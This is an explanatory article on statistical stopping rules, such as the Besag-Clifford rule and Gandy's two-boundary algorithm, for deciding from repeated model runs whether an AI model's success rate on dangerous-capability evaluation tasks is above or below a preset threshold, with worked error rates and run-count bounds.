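# Stopping rules for deciding from sampled runs whether a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

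## The decision and why the number of runs matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would be hazardous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a protected computer network or working out a step in making a biological weapon. The evaluator gives the model tasks that stand in for the hazard and scores its attempts. Models behave somewhat randomly and can fail a task once and solve it on the next try, so evaluators repeat the tasks. A run (also called a rollout) is one complete attempt, scored as a success or a failure. The success rate, p, is the share of runs that would succeed if the evaluator could keep running the tasks forever. Before testing, the evaluator fixes a threshold, c, usually one that the developer has tied to a safety commitment. The evaluator then has to decide whether p, which is unknown, is above or below c.

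The rate p is always that of a particular model on particular tasks, with particular tools and a particular grader. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that what an evaluator observes depends on the model, the elicitation (the prompts, tools and training that bring out what it can do), the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes p even if the model stays the same. For example, p goes up if the model gets better hacking tools or the grader accepts half-finished exploits.

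An evaluator who wrongly places a model above the threshold wastes time and money, because the developer builds unneeded safeguards or holds back a harmless product. Wrongly placing a model below the threshold can lead to the release of a dangerous capability without safeguards. Few people would consider these errors equally bad. Kaur compares them with a loss ratio L, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. Expected loss is lowest if the developer releases the model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to L. With L = 100 and even odds at the start, the test results must lower the odds by a factor of at least 100 before release.

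The likelihood ratio determines how far the results move the odds. It is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For instance, a single success is 1.5 times as probable at a success rate of 30% as at 20%. When the evidence is weak, the ratio is near 1. In one of Kaur's examples, a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, and the evaluator wants to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. This result is 0.77 times as probable at 0.1% as at 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77, far from the 0.01 required when L = 100.

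### A test with 200 runs fixed in advance

In an invented example, the threshold is 20% and the evaluator tolerates at most a 5% chance of each wrong verdict (the error bound ε). By Kaur's reasoning, a stricter bound on missed dangers would often make sense, but equal bounds keep the arithmetic simple. The budget is 200 runs, with 10 runs on each of 20 tasks. We assume for now that the runs are independent, meaning that at a given p the result of one run does not change the probabilities for any other. For example, two runs at p = 20% both succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Repeated runs on the same task usually violate this assumption, and the 200 runs then provide less information than 200 independent runs would.

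The textbook procedure is to choose the number of runs first and look at the results once. It starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator keeps unless the data count strongly against it. For the verdict "above", the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at most 20%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of results at least as extreme as those observed. It is different from the success rate p. At a true rate of exactly 20%, the probability of 50 or more successes in 200 runs is 4.9%, and at lower true rates it is smaller still. A count of 50 therefore has a p-value of 4.9%, and the evaluator may say "above". The corresponding test in the other direction allows "below" at 30 successes or fewer, which have a probability of 4.3% at the threshold. Any count from 31 to 49 gives the verdict "undecided".

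This works well for models far from the threshold. A model with a true rate of 30% gets "above" in about 95% of such tests, and one with a rate of 10% gets "below" in about 99%. At 25%, the chance of "above" drops to about 53%, so nearly half the time the evaluator uses the whole budget without reaching a verdict.

Removing the "undecided" verdict would not solve the problem. If the evaluator reported "below" whenever the observed share was 20% or less, a model with a true rate of 22% would get that verdict about 28% of the time. Even much larger samples can give the wrong verdict when the true rate is close to the threshold. In *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, Stoepker and Castro (2024) give an example with a threshold of 5%, a true rate of 6% and 1,000 random draws, a sample size that many textbooks and papers use. The estimate falls on the wrong side of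 the threshold 7.8% of the time.

A fixed number of runs also wastes effort. If 45 of the first 60 runs succeed, the verdict is already clear, but the plan still requires another 140. This hardly mattered when a run was a single short answer. Now a run may be a long piece of autonomous work, and *Optimal stopping*, an article by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI criticizes fixed designs for continuing to sample where the answer is already clear and running out of budget before settling the hard cases.

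### Looking after every run

Statisticians use the term "peeking" for computing the ordinary p-value after each run and stopping as soon as it falls to 5% or less. Peeking can save runs, but it soon pushes the chance of a false alarm above the error bound. The following results come from an exact calculation for the first 20 runs of a model whose true rate is exactly 20%, so that "above" is a false alarm.

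| Run | Successes needed for "above" | Chance of a false alarm from one test at this run only | Chance of a false alarm at this run or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 6 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| 17 | 7 | 3.8% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 11.1% |

The evaluator can stop and declare the model dangerous after only two runs, because two successes in two runs have a probability of 4%, which is under 5%. If that does not happen, three successes in four runs are enough, and this second opportunity already brings the total probability of error above the 5% allowance. Each test in the third column keeps the error within 5% when used alone, but the evaluator uses all of them and acts on the first significant result. After 20 runs, a tenth of the budget, the error is more than double the allowance, and further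 looks can only increase it.

The chance of missing a danger builds up in the same way, but later. For a model with a true success rate of 20%, having no successes first becomes "significant" at run 14, and the probability of that result is 4.4%. The next point at which the test could wrongly conclude "below" is run 22, with at most one success. By then, the total chance of a wrong "below" has reached 7.0%.

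Intuition is unreliable for deciding when to stop sampling. Stoepker and Castro describe an analyst who has planned 1,000 draws against a threshold of 5%, sees no success in the first 30, and feels confident enough to stop. But if the true rate is exactly 5%, the first 30 draws will contain no success 21% of the time.

With more looks, the inflation gets much worse. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect, running an ordinary test after every 10 pupils per group up to 1,000. With these 100 looks, 37.6% of the trials ended in a false discovery, against 5.1% with a single test at the end. In *Always Valid Inference*, a paper on online experiments that compare two versions of a web page, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note that an experimenter who waits as long as it takes for a significant p-value has an error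 rate of 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) credits Armitage and colleagues with this result in 1969.

The effect of peeking is also hard to see afterwards. A record of 5 successes in 10 runs has a p-value of 3.3% if the evaluator had always planned to do 10 runs. An evaluator who checked after every run, and would have stopped earlier if the results had allowed it, could produce the same record, but their chance of a false alarm by run 10 was 8.1%. Ramdas and Wang (2024) make the general point in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that nobody can reliably detect or correct for peeking from the data without knowing the protocol.

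### What a stopping rule must guarantee

A stopping rule uses only the results so far to say whether to run again or stop, and with which verdict. For the fixed test, it was enough that the chance of a wrong verdict be at most ε at the one moment of looking. A stopping rule has to meet a stronger condition, covering all its looks together:

- if p ≤ c, the probability that the rule *ever* stops with "above" is at most ε;
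- if p > c, the probability that it *ever* stops with "below" is at most ε.

Both conditions must hold for every value of p on their side of the threshold, because the evaluator does not know p. If the budget runs out before the evaluator can decide, the evaluator should report "undecided".

One way to meet the condition is to plan a small number of looks and use a stricter cut-off at each. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply this clinical-trial method to model evaluation. One of their reasons for stopping is that the evaluator can be confident a score has crossed a preset threshold. Their version assumes independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed beforehand. A more demanding approach keeps the guarantee however often the evaluator looks and whenever testing ends. Johari and colleagues define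 an "always valid" p-value that does this. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it is at or below any level s is at most s, even if the stopping time depends on the data.

Such protection makes a test less likely to detect a real effect with a given sample size. In Patra and Jha's simulation, a test of the second kind made false discoveries in only 2.2% of the trials. But when the app had a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the test had detected it in 48% of trials by the time each group reached 400 pupils. A test planned for exactly 400 pupils per group would have detected it in about 81% of trials.

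But stopping early can save many runs. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The best test with a fixed number of flips needs 280. A sequential test that tracks the likelihood ratio needs about 138 flips on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. The comparison slightly favors the sequential test, because the coin has only two possible rates and they are far apart, while a model's rate can be anywhere, including very close to the threshold.

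Some stopping rules save runs without being designed to reach a verdict. In trials on public benchmarks, AISI's open-source tool optstop cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores, though the institute acknowledges that leaner designs would leave less to cut. The tool stops when the estimate of performance is precise enough or has stopped changing, and neither criterion refers to a threshold. If the threshold is 20%, for example, an evaluator who knows that p is between 19% and 22% has a precise estimate but no verdict, while one who knows only that p is between 50% and 90% can conclude that the model crosses it.

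### Two meanings of "sequential Monte Carlo"

Many of the rules an evaluator might borrow come from the literature on sequential Monte Carlo tests. Monte Carlo methods use random samples to approximate a quantity that is hard to calculate, and a sequential test draws those samples one at a time, stopping once there are enough to decide the result. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, give the example of a medical trial. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels "treated" and "untreated" at random, recomputes the difference between the groups, and notes whether it is at least as large as the real difference. If shuffling seldom produces a difference that large, the treatment probably had an effect.

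The null hypothesis in such a test is that the real and shuffled results are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but results can also be exchangeable without being independent. For example, suppose an evaluator picks one task at random and runs it ten times. A success followed by a failure is as probable as a failure followed by a success, but a first success suggests that the task is easy and so makes a second more likely.

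The shuffling test closely matches model evaluation: each shuffle corresponds to a run, and a shuffled difference at least as large as the real one counts as a success. The medical trial's p-value is the long-run share of successes, so here the p-value is itself the unknown success rate. The analyst wants to know whether it is above or below a significance level, usually written alpha, which corresponds to c. The chance of deciding wrongly is called resampling risk, and Gandy (2009), in *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk*, aims to keep it below a chosen limit.

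In machine learning, "sequential Monte Carlo" is better known as a family of algorithms that move a population of weighted samples, called particles, through a series of probability distributions, dropping unpromising particles and copying promising ones. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2020) describes particle filters, which track a hidden state from noisy observations, as one case. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), the particles are unfinished texts, and the algorithm shifts computation towards those that look most likely to meet the user's constraints. These methods approximate a distribution but don't provide a rule for when an evaluator may stop and give a verdict.

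Evaluators who borrow a method from the testing literature need to check what its guarantee covers. Stoepker and Castro distinguish guarantees that hold for the data in hand from those that hold only on average over all the datasets the null hypothesis might have produced. The usual estimate from 1,000 draws has the second kind, so textbooks can call it "valid" even though it errs 7.8% of the time at a true rate of 6%. An evaluator needs the first kind, because one model with one fixed success rate leaves nothing to average over.

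## The Besag-Clifford rule: stop after a fixed number of successes

In 1991, Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published a stopping rule for Monte Carlo tests that ends sampling after a fixed number of successes or a maximum number of draws, whichever comes first. Stoepker and Castro know of no older one, and the rule is still popular because it is simple. An evaluator can apply it to model runs almost unchanged, but its guarantee does not carry over to testing whether a model's success rate is above a threshold.

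### The original test

A Monte Carlo test, such as the shuffling test described earlier, compares one observed statistic with simulated ones. A simulated value at least as large as the observed one is called an exceedance. In the ordinary Monte Carlo test, the analyst fixes the number of draws, M, counts the exceedances, g, and reports a p-value of (g + 1)/(M + 1). The 1 is added to both numbers because the observed value is counted along with the simulated ones.

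Besag and Clifford's rule lets the analyst stop early and still report a valid p-value. The analyst chooses a small number h, such as 10 or 20, and stops at the h-th exceedance or after M draws, whichever comes first. The p-value is

- h/l, if the h-th exceedance comes at draw l;
- (g + 1)/(M + 1), if M draws produce only g exceedances, with g smaller than h.

For example, let h = 10 and M = 999. If the tenth exceedance comes at draw 25, the p-value is 10/25, or 40%. If all 999 draws produce three exceedances, the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

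A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it is at or below any level a with probability at most a. The proof for this rule needs only exchangeability, which makes the observed value equally likely to have any rank among the simulated ones (ignoring ties). For example, the analyst gets a p-value of 10/25 or smaller only if the first 24 draws contain at most nine exceedances. The observed value is then one of the ten largest in the group of 25 made up of itself and those draws, which has probability 10/25. The same argument works for every other p-value the rule can produce.

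*Power of the Sequential Monte Carlo Test* (Silva, Assunção and Costa, 2009) shows that stopping early does not reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at p-values up to alpha, the rule leads to the same decision as a fixed test with h/alpha − 1 draws (rounded up if necessary), and it never needs more draws than that. A higher maximum adds draws without changing any decision. With h = 5 and alpha = 5%, raising the maximum from 100 draws to 999 increases the average number of draws under the null hypothesis from about 19 to about 31.

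### Ten successes at a threshold of 20%

In a model evaluation, a draw corresponds to a run, an exceedance to a success, alpha to the threshold c, and the exact p-value (from unlimited draws) to the success rate p. Reaching h successes means "above", and a p-value of c or less means "below".

In the running example, c is 20%. With h = 10, h/c is 50, so the evaluator needs at most 49 runs. A tenth success at run 49 gives 10/49, or 20.4%, which is still above the threshold. With nine or fewer successes in 49 runs, the result is at most 10/50, or 20%. The evaluator therefore stops and concludes "above" at the tenth success, or concludes "below" if 49 runs produce fewer than ten, so there is no "undecided" verdict.

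If the runs are independent, the chance of "below" at a true rate p is the binomial probability of at most nine successes in 49 runs:

P("below") = Σ C(49, x) pˣ (1 − p)⁴⁹⁻ˣ, summed over x = 0, 1, …, 9,

where C(49, x) is the number of ways to place x successes among 49 runs. This gives the following results.

| True success rate | Chance of "below" | Chance of "above" | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
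| 10% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 48.9 |
| 15% | 80.9% | 19.1% | 47.6 |
| 20% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 43.9 |
| 25% | 18.3% | 81.7% | 38.5 |
| 30% | 4.8% | 95.2% | 33.1 |
| 60% | below 0.1% | above 99.9% | 16.7 |

The evaluator wanted at most a 5% chance of each wrong verdict. But a model with a true rate of 25% receives a "below" verdict 18.3% of the time, and a model just above 20% receives one almost half the time. The chance of missing a dangerous model falls to 5% only at a true rate of about 30%. False alarms are about as common, since a model with a true rate of 15% receives an "above" verdict in 19.1% of evaluations.

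Allowing more than 49 runs does not help if h stays at 10, because a tenth success at run 50 or later gives a p-value of 20% or less, so the verdict is "below" either way. The evaluator could use the rest of the budget by raising h to 40, which allows up to 199 runs. The chance of a "below" verdict then drops to about 4% if the true rate is 25%, but it is still about 49% if the true rate is just above the threshold.

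An evaluator could also keep h = 10 but require 80 runs with at most nine successes before deciding "below". The chance of a wrong "below" would then be at most about 3%, but a model at exactly 20% would wrongly get "above" about 97% of the time. A single cut-off cannot keep both errors small near the threshold, so Gandy's method, described in the next section, uses two boundaries.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

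The Besag-Clifford p-value is valid despite these high error rates, because its guarantee holds on average over the values the observed statistic could have taken. In a medical trial, another group of patients would have produced another difference between treated and untreated, and so another exact p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, that exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%.

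Suppose we pick the model's success rate in the example at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each number of successes in 49 runs, from 0 to 49, then has probability 1/50. Ten of these 50 counts lead to "below", so the chance of "below" is 20%, exactly as guaranteed.

But this guarantee is of little use to an evaluator. It concerns how often the rule gives "below" across all these models, including those for which "below" is correct. The guaranteed rate is also 20%, not 5%, because the original test uses alpha as both the p-value threshold and the permitted error rate. The rule doesn't use the evaluator's separate error bound, ε. Even if success rates were spread evenly in this way, about 11% of the "below" verdicts would go to models above the threshold.

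The two problems also differ in what counts as an error. In the original test, an error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, such as announcing that a useless drug works. For the evaluator, an error is putting p on the wrong side of c. Stoepker and Castro confirm that the Besag-Clifford p-value's guarantee holds only on average over datasets, not for the data in hand, which is what an evaluator needs.

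### Where the rule saves runs

The rule saves many runs when successes are common but very few when they are rare. A model with a true success rate of 60% needs about 17 runs on average, while one at 10% nearly always needs all 49. Silva and Assunção, in *Optimal Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Test*, attribute this to the rule having an upper boundary at h exceedances (here, successes) and a maximum number of draws, but no lower boundary.

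This suited Besag and Clifford's purpose. An analyst usually stops investigating after a large p-value, but a small one may be a discovery, so its precise value matters. The rule also saves many runs when the null hypothesis is true, because the exact p-value is then often large. If we again spread the success rate evenly between 0 and 100%, the rule with h = 10 needs only 25.5 runs on average.

An evaluator whose models mostly fail the test would save far fewer runs. The original rule continues to run 49 even if every run fails. The verdict is already certain after 40 straight failures, because the remaining nine runs can add at most nine successes. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024) describes a version that can stop at any time, which belongs with the betting tests discussed later.

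### Comparing a new model with a reference model

The original guarantee does hold for testing whether a new model scores higher than a reference model, such as an earlier release that the evaluator already understands. The new model's score replaces the observed statistic, and the reference model's scores replace the simulated values. The null hypothesis is that the new score is exchangeable with the reference scores, as if it came from one more attempt by the reference model.

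Suppose the budget is 200 runs, and one "pass" is a set of ten runs, one on each of ten tasks, scored by the number of successes. The evaluator gives the new model one pass, then gives the reference model repeated passes on the same tasks. With h = 1 and a significance level of 5%, the test needs at most 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 reference passes, so the two models together use at most 200 runs. The evaluator stops as soon as a reference pass scores at least as high as the new model's pass. If none of the 19 does, the p-value is 1/20 and the evaluator concludes that the new model scores higher.

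Ties are common with such small scores. Fischer and Ramdas break them at random. Counting them as exceedances, as here, also keeps the test valid but makes it more conservative.

If the models behave identically on the test, the chance of wrongly concluding that the new one scores higher is at most 5%. Averaging over the observed statistic is appropriate here because the new score is the random result of one pass. The test would also need fewer than four reference passes on average in this case.

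But the comparison can easily miss a real difference. If the reference model succeeds in 10% of runs and the new model in 30%, and all runs are independent, the new model beats all 19 reference scores only about 37% of the time. An evaluator with stored reference runs from an earlier evaluation could use longer passes, which would detect such a difference more often.

The evaluator must also test both models under the same conditions. If the evaluator spends a week improving the prompts for the new model but reuses old prompts for the reference model, the new model may score higher because of the better prompts.

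Even a well-run comparison between two models doesn't establish whether either one crosses a 20% threshold. It may detect a rise from 2% to 8% when both rates are below the threshold, or find no difference between two models with rates of 40%, which are both above it. *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests* (Howes, 2023) notes that Monte Carlo tests need a null hypothesis that the analyst can sample from, which helps explain why the guarantee covers the comparison but not the threshold question. An evaluator can run a particular reference model, but "some model with a rate of at most 20%" describes many models and gives no single distribution to sample from.

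A large p-value is also weak evidence that the models are equally capable. Bunea and Besag, in *MCMC in I x J x K Contingency Tables*, warn against reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and consider p-values more useful at the start of an analysis than for confirming a conclusion. That suggests using the comparison for screening. A clear increase over a reference model would be a good reason to run a full threshold test, but finding no clear increase would not justify skipping it, especially when the comparison would usually miss a tripled success rate.

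### Exchangeable draws from a Markov chain

The proof of the rule used exchangeability but not independence. *Generalized Monte-Carlo Significance Tests* (Besag and Clifford, 1989) had already exploited this difference. It considered problems in which the analyst cannot easily produce independent draws and has to use a Markov chain, a sequence of random changes that each depend only on the current state. For example, Bunea and Besag want to compare a table of counts with random tables that have the same totals. They cannot draw such tables directly, but they can start from the observed table and repeatedly alter a few cells in ways that preserve the totals.

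The obvious method, running the chain forward from the observed data and recording a draw every so often, can produce a badly wrong test. If the null hypothesis is true, each draw has the right distribution on its own. But neighboring draws resemble each other and the observed data always come first, so the order matters and the draws are not exchangeable. Howes mentions cases in which the chance of a p-value at or below alpha is of the order of the square root of alpha. For alpha = 1%, that would mean a false alarm rate of around 10%.

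Besag and Clifford's "parallel" method solves the problem in two steps:

1. Run the chain backward from the observed data for a fixed number of steps, to reach a starting point.
2. From that starting point, run the chain forward for the same number of steps, many times independently. The end of each forward run is one draw.

If the null hypothesis is true, the observed data look like the end of one more forward run from the same starting point. Given the starting point, the observed data and the draws are therefore independent and have the same distribution. If the starting point is unknown, they are dependent, because they all tend to resemble it, but every ordering of them is equally probable. They are therefore exchangeable, so the ranking argument works as before. Bunea and Besag caution that the argument fails if the analyst runs backward to a new starting point for each draw.

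In Besag and Clifford's other method, called "serial", the analyst places the observed data at a random position in one long chain and fills in the rest by running backward and forward from there. According to Bunea and Besag, the 1991 paper contains sequential versions of both methods, so an analyst can also stop these tests early.

The p-values are valid even if the chain moves so slowly that it visits only a small fraction of the possible states, though the test is then less likely to detect a false null hypothesis. Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas (2026), in *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing*, build on the parallel method because it doesn't require knowing how quickly the influence of the chain's starting point fades. Howes also shows that if the number of steps is fixed, the parallel method's p-value may not approach the exact one even with unlimited draws, because it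 converges to a value that depends on the random starting point.

Shared tasks affect model runs in much the same way. Suppose a model always solves a quarter of the tasks in a large collection and never solves the others, so its overall success rate is 25%. An evaluator picks one task at random and runs the model on it up to 49 times. The results are exchangeable, but they are either all successes or all failures. The rule with h = 10 now gives "below" 75% of the time, compared with 18.3% for independent runs. In a comparison with a reference model, using the same task for both would not raise the false alarm rate, because under the null hypothesis the task affects both in the same way.

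## Boundaries that limit the chance of a wrong verdict at every true rate

Gandy's 2009 algorithm replaces the single cut-off of the Besag-Clifford rule with two boundaries, one for each verdict. It keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below ε whatever the true rate is, but the evaluator cannot know beforehand how many runs the test will take. The method assumes that runs are independent.

### Resampling risk

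Suppose an evaluator estimates the success rate p as the share of runs that succeeded and gives the verdict that matches the estimate. The resampling risk is the chance that the estimate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of c:

- if p ≤ c, it is the probability that the estimate is above c;
- if p > c, it is the probability that the estimate is at or below c.

Gandy motivates the idea with statistician Leon Gleser's "first law of applied statistics", which says that two people who use the same method on the same data should reach the same conclusion. Monte Carlo tests can break this law because each analyst draws different random samples. Two evaluators who give the same model the same tasks can disagree for the same reason.

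The risk of a wrong verdict can be large even with many draws. For a threshold of 10%, a true value of 11% and 999 draws, Gandy reports a risk of 14.6%, a figure that goes back to a 1984 paper by Karl-Heinz Jöckel. No fixed number of draws brings the worst-case risk below 50%. Let A(p) be the chance of the verdict "above" at true rate p. With a fixed number of draws, A(p) is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps. At the threshold, p = c, "above" is wrong and the risk is A(c). Just above c, "below" is wrong and the risk is almost exactly 1 − A(c). Since A(c) and 1 − A(c) add up to 1, at least one of them is 50% or more.

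In the 200-run test without an "undecided" verdict, a model at exactly 20% is wrongly judged "above" 46% of the time, and a model barely over 20% is wrongly judged "below" 54% of the time. More runs narrow the range of true rates where the risk of a wrong verdict is high, but the risk stays high right around 20%.

The argument also covers sequential rules that have a maximum number of runs and must end with "above" or "below". Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, compared six such rules with a maximum of about 13,000 draws, and all six had a risk of at least 50% at the threshold. An evaluator who wants a small risk at every true rate must therefore either run without a limit or sometimes answer "undecided". Gandy's algorithm has no limit, but an evaluator with a budget can still use it and report "undecided" when the money runs out, because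 stopping early only removes opportunities to give a wrong verdict.

### Two boundaries and a spending sequence

After each run n, the algorithm compares the number of successes so far, S, with an upper boundary U(n) and a lower boundary L(n).

1. The evaluator chooses a spending sequence, ε(1), ε(2), and so on, which never decreases and approaches ε from below. The value ε(n) is the largest chance of each wrong verdict that the rule may have used up by run n. Gandy's standard choice is ε(n) = ε × n/(k + n), which spends half the allowance in the first k runs.
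2. The evaluator assumes that the true rate is exactly c and calculates, for every possible S, the probability that the test is still going after run n − 1 with that many successes. One more run turns S into S + 1 with probability c and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − c, which gives the probabilities for run n.
3. U(n) is the smallest count for which the total probability of having reached the upper boundary, at run n or earlier, is at most ε(n). L(n) is the largest count that satisfies the same condition for the lower boundary.
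4. If S is at least U(n), the evaluator stops and says "above". If S is at most L(n), the evaluator stops and says "below". Otherwise the model gets another run.

An earlier algorithm by Davidson and MacKinnon had a similar aim, but Gandy notes that it did not account for repeated looks and so did not achieve the bound. Step 3 accounts for them by adding up the error from all looks so far. None of the steps uses the model's results, so an evaluator can calculate the boundaries and publish them before the first run.

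### The first boundary values for a threshold of 20%

With c = 20%, ε = 5% and k = 50, three successes in the first three runs have a probability of 0.8% at the threshold. This is above the allowance of 0.28% at run 3, so the test continues. Four successes in four runs have a probability of 0.16%, which is below the allowance of 0.37% at run 4, so the verdict is "above".

At run 5, four successes are no longer enough. A model could reach four by succeeding in three of the first four runs and again in the fifth, which has a probability of 0.51%. Adding the 0.16% chance of a wrong verdict from earlier runs gives 0.67%, which is more than the 0.45% allowed. Repeating this calculation for later runs gives the following values.

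| Verdict | Result that ends the test | Chance of this wrong verdict so far, at p = 20% | Allowance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "above" | 4 successes by run 4 | 0.16% | 0.37% |
| "above" | 5 successes by run 7 | 0.55% | 0.61% |
| "above" | 6 successes by run 9 | 0.66% | 0.76% |
| "above" | 7 successes by run 12 | 0.85% | 0.97% |
| "above" | 8 successes by run 15 | 1.03% | 1.15% |
| "above" | 9 successes by run 19 | 1.35% | 1.38% |
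| "below" | no success by run 20 | 1.15% | 1.43% |
| "below" | 1 success by run 30 | 1.77% | 1.88% |

By run 20, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4%, compared with 11.1% for repeatedly checking an ordinary test. Most of the allowed false-alarm chance remains for later runs.

The constant k matters when the budget is small. Gandy's default is 1,000, which suits computer simulations that can quickly make thousands of draws. With that value, "above" would take six straight successes at the start and "below" 30 straight failures, and by run 200 the rule would have used only a sixth of its error allowance. Gandy also gives an example with k = 5, the same 20% threshold and a very loose error bound of 40%. In that example, two successes within three runs mean "above", and seven straight failures mean "below".

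When the number of runs is capped, Ding and colleagues suggest a truncated spending sequence, which spends none of the allowed error probability before a chosen minimum number of runs and spends the rest at the maximum. In the running example, the rule with k = 50 would have spent 4 of its 5 percentage points by run 200, and the evaluator could spend the last one there.

### Why the threshold is the only rate to check

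The calculation uses only the rate c, but the guarantee has to hold for every rate. Gandy extends it to other rates by imagining two models tested side by side, one with success rate p and the other with a higher rate q. On each run, both models share one random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first model succeeds if the number is at most p, and the second succeeds if it is at most q. Each model then has the right success rate, and the second succeeds whenever the first does.

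The second model's count therefore never falls behind the first's. If the first model reaches the upper boundary before touching the lower one, the second must also have done so by the same run. So the chance of an "above" verdict never falls as the true rate rises. For a model with a rate under 20%, that chance is no higher than at exactly 20%, where the construction limits it to 5%. The same argument with the directions reversed covers "below".

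Since the argument treats each boundary separately, the two verdicts can have different error bounds. An evaluator who considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm could allow a 5% chance of a wrong "above" and a 0.5% chance of a wrong "below".

### What Gandy's theorems guarantee

Gandy's first theorem shows that the chance of ever reaching the wrong boundary is at most ε for every p, and that the expected number of runs is finite for every p except c. The theorem holds if ε is under 50% and the amounts that the spending sequence releases at successive runs do not shrink exponentially. The standard sequence meets the second condition.

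The condition keeps the boundaries close enough to c. Gandy shows that U(n) is at most about √(n × ln(1/a)/2) above c × n, where a is the allowance released at run n. As a share of n, this distance shrinks to zero, and the same holds for the lower boundary. If a model's true rate is 25%, its observed share of successes settles near 25% while the upper boundary falls towards 20%, so the share must eventually cross the boundary. From some point on, the probability that the test is still going falls at least exponentially with the number of runs.

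The second theorem shows that if ε is at most 25%, the observed share of successes when sampling stops is always on the same side of c as the verdict. The resampling risk is therefore also at most ε.

Limiting the chance of a wrong verdict doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the success rate. If an evaluation stops after a model succeeds in its first four runs, the estimate is 100%, though the result supports only the conclusion that the true rate is above 20%. Stoepker and Castro ran Gandy's algorithm 1,000 times with a true value of 4% and a threshold of 5%, and warn that the final estimates can be well below the true value. An evaluator who wants to report a rate needs an interval that accounts for the stopping rule, and Gandy gives a method for calculating one.

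The guarantee also covers only sampling error. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025), which uses Gandy's boundaries to decide a permutation test, notes that the tolerance is separate from the error rates of the underlying test. Likewise, a 5% bound in a model evaluation does not cover the risk that the tasks are too easy or the elicitation too weak.

### The fewest runs that any such rule can need

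Gandy gives a lower bound on the average number of runs needed by any rule whose resampling risk is at most ε at all rates. For any rate p above c, such a rule can also test whether a model's true rate is exactly c or exactly p, with an error of at most ε in each case. The fastest test between two fixed rates is the likelihood-ratio test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the subject of the next section. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average.

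Wald's test follows the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between p and c, and stops when it reaches roughly ln((1 − ε)/ε) or minus that amount. If the true rate is p, the first happens with probability of about 1 − ε and the second with probability of about ε. The average value at the end is therefore (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε). Each run adds, on average,

D(p, c) = p × ln(p/c) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)),

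a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Dividing the total by the amount per run gives the bound:

expected runs at rate p ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε) / D(p, c).

The same formula holds for rates below c. It is approximate because the last run usually carries the ratio slightly past its limit, but Gandy notes that an exact inequality can replace it.

With ε = 5%, the numerator is 2.65. For a threshold of 20%, the lower bound is about 94 runs at a true rate of 30%, 359 at 25% and 2,170 at 22%. Close to the threshold, D is roughly (p − c)² / (2c(1 − c)), so halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the bound. By contrast, cutting ε fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, raises the bound only 2.6-fold. Gandy's algorithm, with its standard spending sequence, comes fairly close to this bound in the cases he plots.

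Very near the threshold, a rule needs somewhat more runs than the formula suggests. The bound assumes a test designed for one particular p, while a real rule has to work at every distance from c. R. H. Farrell showed in 1964 that this adds a factor that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/D. *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates the theorem for deciding whether the mean of normally distributed data is positive or negative. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) extends it to a much wider class of independent data, again for tests that are certain to stop eventually when the null hypothesis is false. The factor grows extremely slowly, and at a true rate of 22% the double logarithm is only about 1.9.

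### Why the average length is infinite

If the true rate is exactly c, the chance of ever reaching either boundary is at most 2ε. In the running example, at least 90% of tests of a model whose true rate is exactly 20% would go on forever.

The problem remains even though no real model is likely to have a rate of exactly 20%. Suppose the evaluator tests many models whose rates vary according to a probability density that is positive at and near c. Although the expected number of runs is finite for each model, its average over all models is infinite.

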